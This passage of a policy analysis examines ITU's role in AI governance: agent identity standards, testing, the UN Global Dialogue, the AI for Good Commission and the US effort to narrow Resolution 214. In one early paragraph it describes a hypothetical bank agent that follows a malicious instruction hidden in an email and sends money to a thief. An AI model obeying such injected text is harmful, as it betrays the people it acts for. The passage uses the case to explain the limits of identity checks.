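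A verifiable identity would let the supplier answer its questions about the agent. The buyer's organisation would issue its agent a signed credential stating whom the agent acts for and within what limits. The supplier could check the signature, limits and expiry date automatically, and if something went wrong, both sides would have a record of who was responsible. This would make it harder for an agent to impersonate someone or exceed its authority, two of the risks that ITU (2026) gave as reasons for starting this work.

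Bogdan-Martin compared such identities to telephone numbers and digital certificates, both of which came out of ITU. The certificate is a much better comparison because it comes with a cryptographic proof that is very hard to forge. A telephone number only tells a network where to send a call, and fraudsters regularly fake the number shown on a victim's screen.

Certificates also show the limits of verifying identity. A fraudulent shopping site can have a valid certificate, because the certificate confirms who controls the web address, not whether they are honest. Similarly, a bank's agent with a valid credential might read a malicious instruction hidden in an email and send money to a thief, and every identity check would pass. The credential could cap the loss and help investigators afterwards, but it wouldn't stop the agent from following the instruction.

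The terms of reference that ITU adopted for its new focus group state that "identity alone is insufficient" and that people must keep re-evaluating whether to trust an agent, using evidence of its behaviour. Bogdan-Martin blurred the distinction between identifying an agent and trusting it when she said that trusted identities would allow agents to work with humans "safely across critical domains".

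The work is at an early stage. By June 2026 the study group on security had 25 items on AI agents, 17 of which it had opened at that month's meeting, according to ITU-T Study Group 17's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026). The group had approved none of them, though one, on security requirements for AI systems, had reached the "determined" stage.

ITU announced the focus group on 9 July, the day after Bogdan-Martin's keynote. What she calls "the identity layer of the age of artificial intelligence" is still mostly a work programme. The group's planned output includes definitions, reference designs and a study of how X.509 might be adapted to agents. *SAVE THE DATE! Paris Week 2026* (2026), published by the Secure Identity Alliance, one of the group's supporters, lists the first meeting for 30 November and 1 December in Paris and puts the effort's backing at 42 member states and 47 companies.

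### Shared ways of testing

If an AI system's identity can't show that it behaves well, somebody has to test its behaviour. Two laboratories can test the same chatbot and reach different results because they asked different questions, used different languages or set different pass marks. A shared method would make their results comparable, and it could also require tests in languages such as Kiswahili as well as English.

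At the 2025 summit, ITU held a workshop and an open dialogue on testing. Bogdan-Martin said afterwards that they showed an urgent need to share knowledge about standards and to close gaps in testing skills and methods, and she offered to keep convening the discussions. The offer was sensible, because her argument depends on tests that people accept. But holding more discussions is still far from agreeing on a test, and methods for judging how an advanced model behaves are much less settled than methods for checking a signature.

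### Too slow, and written by others?

The Next Web's *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026) criticises the timetable, calling a focus group "a slow instrument", and predicts that companies will set their own standards before it finishes. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the security study group, had said in ITU's announcement the day before that it was deliberately taking time to get the foundations right. Taking time is reasonable for identity standards, since a good credential format can outlast many generations of AI models, as X.509 has outlasted many generations of computers. It is less suitable for tests of model behaviour, which may be out of date by the time a committee approves them.

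A more serious worry is that bodies other than ITU will write the standards that matter. In ITU's *Why standards are key to agentic AI security and digital IDs*, Taddei compares the scale of the task to the Open Systems Interconnection model, a framework for computer networks from the 1980s. The precedent is awkward because engineers still use the model's vocabulary, but the Internet runs on a rival set of protocols that the IETF maintains. C2PA wrote the main provenance specification, and China already has national standards for how agents identify themselves. ITU's focus group has also excluded the protocols that agents use from its scope.

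ITU can still be useful when others write the specifications first. The Secure Identity Alliance developed a specification for connecting the parts of national identity systems, and ITU has since published it as a Recommendation, which gives it international standing. ITU's security study group has also asked the IETF to map where the two bodies' work on agents overlaps. For AI, adopting and connecting other organisations' specifications may be a more realistic role for ITU than writing its own.

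Participation in standards work is also uneven. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* found Chinese companies and institutions prominent in the standards programme at the 2026 summit, while American companies were heavily represented at the wider event. Consensus gives every participant a voice, and ITU's focus groups are free to join and allow remote participation. But a company that can send five engineers to every meeting will shape a draft more than a ministry that sends one official to a few of them, and the agent group works only in English. The Seoul summit had 65 countries, far fewer than the 170 Bogdan-Martin counted at AI for Good that year. She has said that countries can't be expected to apply safeguards "they had no role in designing", and many AI standards have a problem by that test.

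Engineers also can't settle disputes about values. If two groups of borrowers repay loans at different rates, a lender's AI system generally can't have equal error rates for both groups and also give scores that mean the same thing for both. Choosing between these goals is a political decision, even if it appears in a technical document. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* (2025) warns that standards can become de facto regulation once laws refer to them, and that their drafters often use vaguer words such as "ethics" or "trust" instead of "human rights".

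The standards bodies have at least acknowledged the problem. In Seoul they promised to take social effects into account and to study how standards and human rights affect each other, according to ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025). Bogdan-Martin's answer is that governments agree on the values first and engineers then apply them. That works where governments have agreed, but they mostly haven't on agents. The focus group's terms of reference also exclude AI governance, so somebody else will have to decide questions such as when an agent must reveal whose orders it is following.

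## Should ITU have a part in governing AI?

Bogdan-Martin wants governments to settle questions about AI governance at the United Nations, with every country present and ITU helping to run the meetings. She has not asked for the power to regulate AI. In her July 2025 address to ITU's AI Governance Dialogue, according to Digital Watch's transcript, she left laws to governments, responsible development to companies, and the evaluation of models to academics and engineers. She said the UN system's job was to coordinate, convene and keep human rights in view. The United States wants ITU to do less than this, and some critics doubt that ITU is independent enough of the AI industry to do it well.

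### Her case

ITU held its first AI Governance Day on 29 May 2024, the day before that year's summit. In her welcome speech, Bogdan-Martin said she wanted ITU to offer the most "inclusive, diverse, neutral, and global platform" for AI. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford, who moderated, wrote in ITU's report on the day that AI principles had mostly remained too abstract to apply directly.

She made a fuller argument in 2025, after ITU had renamed the meeting the AI Governance Dialogue. She said more than 100 countries had no meaningful voice in global discussions of AI governance. She welcomed the AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and Kigali, but argued that the UN's global reach could make governance more inclusive. ITU has to include all its member states, even the difficult ones, while a government hosting its own summit can choose whom to invite.

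Her other two requirements were capacity and standards. She used "capacity" to mean both compute and officials who know how to assess, buy and use AI systems. Officials matter to her case because a ministry gains little from a seat at a meeting if it has nobody to send or nobody who can follow the discussion.

Bogdan-Martin supported the case for inclusion by pointing out that the 2025 summit had participants from 170 countries. That shows ITU can bring together people from almost everywhere, but attending a summit is much less than having a say in the rules. Her better example was an official at a lunch that day who asked the other governments at the table for help. She called this a reminder that dialogue can lead to cooperation, but didn't say whether anyone helped him.

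### What ITU already does within the UN

ITU and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, run the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which coordinates more than 60 UN bodies. The group has written ethical principles for the UN's own use of AI and a white paper on AI governance. ITU also compiles a yearly list of the UN's AI projects, which grew from 406 to 729 from one edition to the next. Some of that growth may come from fuller reporting, and the list doesn't show whether the projects worked. But it lets agencies see what others are already doing, which is useful in a system this large.

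ITU's most important role is in two bodies that the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. ITU shares the secretariat of both with UNESCO and the UN's technology envoy. It helped select the panel's members and organise the consultations before the first Dialogue. In ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), Bogdan-Martin welcomed the Assembly's decision to create the Dialogue. The chairs of ITU's 2025 meeting had drawn up "Ten Pillars", which ITU offered in the same report as material for the Dialogue.

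ITU's secretariat drafts papers, arranges speakers and sorts submissions, which gives its staff some influence over what governments discuss, even though they don't vote. Outsiders find this part of Bogdan-Martin's role the hardest to inspect.

### What the Global Dialogue produced

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In *Remarks at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Bogdan-Martin (2026) compared it with the UN's response to the Internet, which had been in homes for a decade before governments and others met in Geneva to discuss it. She said the UN had needed only three years this time. The comparison is a fair measure of how quickly the UN called a meeting, but it is little guide to how quickly governments can agree.

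All 193 UN member states could take part in the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and delegations from 163 countries came, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum in which all 193 sat at the same table, but about 30 stayed away. Far more governments still attended than have attended any invitation-only summit.

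The result was a summary by the two chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who identified four areas of "emerging convergence". One, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, was that AI holds great promise for development if countries build the capacity to use it, not just get access to it. Another was that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI. Bogdan-Martin has argued both points for years. They are also easy for governments to accept, because agreeing with them doesn't commit anyone to spending money.

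The chairs' summary isn't binding. Civil society groups had asked for red lines, including bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that makes chemical or biological weapons more dangerous, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. CADE's account of the summary lists the protection of human rights and children among the themes but mentions no bans.

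Groups also disagreed about priorities in the consultations, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. ITU has the most expertise in training and infrastructure, so a forum where governments have the most weight will probably keep asking for what ITU already offers, and may give less time to the dangers that worried the scientific panel.

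Tanner and colleagues also summarise a private discussion among AI policy specialists later that month. Several were fairly positive about the Dialogue, and more than one saw it as the first real chance for governments of poorer countries to shape AI governance. Others found the talks abstract. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The panel has a three-year term, but its chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise its evidence. The panel can assess AI and governments can discuss it at the Dialogue, but neither body can order a company to change anything.

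### A commission full of chief executives

ITU launched its own high-level group, the AI for Good Global Commission, in the same month. Its chairs are Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. Bogdan-Martin is permanent vice-chair, and ITU is the secretariat. The commission first met at the summit on 8 July and will meet there every year. Its *Strategic Overview* gives the commission's purpose as finding "practical pathways" to trusted AI, responsible innovation and greater human capability.

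The list of 44 founding members that ITEdgeNews published breaks down roughly like this:

| Members' main affiliation | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and investment firms | 27 | Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, ZTE |
| National governments | 8 | Rwanda, Estonia, Iceland, Nigeria, Singapore |
| International organisations | 6 | ITU, UNESCO, the World Trade Organization |
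| Other bodies | 3 | GSMA, the mobile operators' association |

The group includes some countries that richer governments often overlook, such as Namibia and Togo. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has a member, although companies from both countries do. No member comes from a university, a trade union or a human rights organisation. More members are due to join, so ITU could still fill these gaps.

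Company heads can commit money and equipment, so including them makes sense if the aim is to get chips, networks and training to places that lack them. According to Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026), the Commission is most likely to succeed in bringing AI to people without Internet access, and is unlikely to agree on concrete goals in other areas while governments disagree so much on regulation.

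The Commission's plans go well beyond access, however. It also means to examine how the concentration of computing power affects AI, and its members include the heads of Nvidia and Amazon, which profit from that concentration. The AI for Good Global Commission's *About Us* also lists the "appropriate level and sources of intervention" needed for responsible AI among its subjects. A group in which companies hold most of the seats is a poor judge of how much anyone should regulate them, though companies should give evidence on the question. Publishing members' financial interests and having outside researchers write the analysis would help.

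### What member states told ITU to do

The main mandate for ITU's work on AI is *Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*, in which member states told ITU to work on AI "within its mandate and core competencies". They told it to continue its work on AI related to telecommunications, including ways to make networks more efficient, and to help build the networks that AI needs. They also told the Secretary-General to keep working with other UN agencies on uses of AI for development, and named AI for Good as an example.

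That covers much of what ITU does, such as an AI advice service for small farmers in Lesotho it is developing with the UN's food agency. But the words "governance", "regulation" and "ethics" do not appear in the resolution. ITU can point to other mandates for its governance work, including General Assembly resolutions and later decisions by its own standards and development conferences. It had a weaker basis for its own AI Governance Day in 2024, which came before most of these. Bogdan-Martin could reasonably have relied on the instructions to share information and cooperate with other organisations, but that was a broad reading of them.

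The United States helped write these limits. Canada and the United States' *Draft New Resolution* (2022) proposed that ITU's AI work "should remain within the mandate and core competencies of the Union related to telecommunications". It also listed the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO as bodies that had already produced guidance on trustworthy AI. European governments submitted their own draft, and the final resolution combined the two. One of its instructions to the Secretary-General, on where to focus ITU's efforts, matches the North American draft almost word for word.

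The Biden administration already wanted ITU's AI work to stay close to telecommunications, though it did not want the work to stop. Australia, Canada and the United States (2024) proposed a further resolution on ITU's standards for AI "in support of" telecommunications.

### The American objection

The Trump administration has gone much further. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the UN's scientific panel. The United States did attend the Global Dialogue in July, which drew more than 60 ministers,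 but it sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland. She spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty.

The United States then proposed rewriting Resolution 214. Its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) lists the proposal as Addendum 10, posted on 25 October, about two weeks before the Doha conference opened. Anthony Rutkowski, the former ITU counsellor, writes in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution* that the proposal would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", remove references to shared concerns, and prohibit ITU from doing work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics. It was one of six proposals on the resolution. The others, which Rutkowski calls modest, came from African, European and Arab regional groups, from Australia, and from China, India and Viet Nam together.

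The change of name is the strangest part. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, so a strict reader could take the new resolution to exclude the ordinary machine learning that phone companies use to manage their networks. The Americans may simply have preferred the term. The prohibition on supporting AI governance is easier to interpret. Since October 2025 ITU has run a course called "AI governance in practice", in which officials draft five-year plans for their own countries. The prohibition would presumably have ended that course, although helping a government write its own plan is close to the opposite of centralised control.

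The ban would also have forced ITU to cancel or rename its AI Governance Dialogue. ITU's place in the secretariat of the separate UN Dialogue would have been harder to resolve, because that Dialogue belongs to the General Assembly, not to ITU's members.

The complaint about central control is a weak reply to what Bogdan-Martin has proposed. She wants ITU to host, train and write voluntary standards, none of which gives it authority over an American company. The American worry makes more sense if it is about where such work could lead. Governments can turn voluntary standards into law, and regular meetings can create an expectation that governments will eventually negotiate something. Some states also came to Doha with proposals to extend ITU's role to parts of the Internet that other organisations manage, and the Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports the open Internet, opposed them,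 according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

The United States has reasons to back Bogdan-Martin even though it opposes much of her AI agenda. Most of ITU's work concerns spectrum, satellites and networks, where American companies have a lot at stake. The United States probably prefers an experienced American in the post to an unknown successor, and it can try to limit her AI work through the resolutions she has to follow.

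The United States does cooperate with other countries on AI, but it prefers to choose its partners. In June 2026, it and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in Washington supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Bogdan-Martin says this kind of arrangement leaves out more than 100 countries.

### What happened in Doha

The conference ended on 27 November 2026, and 158 of the 179 member states that attended signed its Final Acts. CircleID reports that governments agreed to advance AI standards for security and interoperability and to build technical expertise in developing countries. ITU's closing summary has a similar AI item and doesn't mention governance.

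That omission is weak evidence of an American success, because the 2022 resolution didn't mention governance either. Member states may have accepted part of the American text, rejected it and made small changes, or left the resolution as it was. The final text of Resolution 214 is not publicly available. ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on the closing day, but only authorised users can open them. This is a poor way to announce what its members decided about AI, given that ITU's head argues that everyone should have a voice in AI governance.

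### Is the summit neutral?

Bogdan-Martin claims that ITU is neutral. It is fairly neutral between governments, as far as a UN agency can be, because it answers to all of them, but its neutrality towards the AI industry is harder to show. Companies sponsor the summit, some of them sit on the Commission, and the consulting firm Deloitte worked with ITU on a report that covers AI regulation among other subjects. ITU also benefits from excitement about AI. In its March 2026 report to its Council, it credited AI for Good with "viral moments that significantly elevate ITU's visibility and credibility".

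This gives ITU reasons to avoid embarrassing the companies it depends on, but it doesn't prove that a sponsor has changed what ITU does. In July 2025 Abeba Birhane, an AI researcher at Trinity College Dublin, said that organisers had pressed her shortly before her keynote at the summit to remove material about the war in Gaza and the conduct of technology companies. Diplomatic caution about a war is common at the UN, even if it fits badly with a promise of open debate. Asking a speaker to soften criticism of a company would be much harder to defend. Her account alone doesn't establish the organisers' motives, but ITU could reduce suspicion by publishing its rules for reviewing speakers' slides, along with what each sponsor pays and gets in return.

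Other groups are more concerned about who gets heard. After the Global Dialogue, the Global Network Initiative, whose members include companies and human rights groups, helped bring together people from civil society, universities, industry and international bodies. Participants wanted to know more about how the organisers had shaped the agenda and used the submissions, according to its *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). They also discussed what it would take to include affected communities in more than a symbolic way. As part of the secretariat, ITU could fairly easily help with the first request by showing which submissions led to which agenda items.

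The American government wants ITU to stay out of AI governance altogether. Most of the civil society critics instead want firmer commitments in the UN process, which a weaker ITU would not give them.

### What divides the parties

The disagreement is partly about whether bringing every government together changes what they do afterwards, as Bogdan-Martin believes. ITU could test this by following up with the officials who take its governance course to see whether their countries adopt the plans they drafted and whether those plans help. If few of the plans help, the case for spending ITU's money on networks instead becomes much stronger.

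The American fear of gradual expansion can also be partly tested. One test is whether governments try to turn the Global Dialogue into a permanent negotiation at its second meeting, in May 2027. Others are how many countries make ITU's AI standards compulsory, and whether those standards deal with technical matters such as identity checks or start to cover what an AI system may say.

If ITU withdrew from AI governance, excluded countries might turn to China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, which would have its headquarters in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. If many more join because they have no other forum, keeping ITU out could leave the United States with less influence over AI governance. This argument for ITU's role is much weaker if countries join both organizations or keep using the UN anyway.

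Evidence can't settle the rest of the disagreement. A government that thinks each country should regulate AI alone, or only with allies, will object to a universal forum even if it is well run. Bogdan-Martin thinks the countries that AI will affect should help write its rules, presumably even if including them slows agreement.
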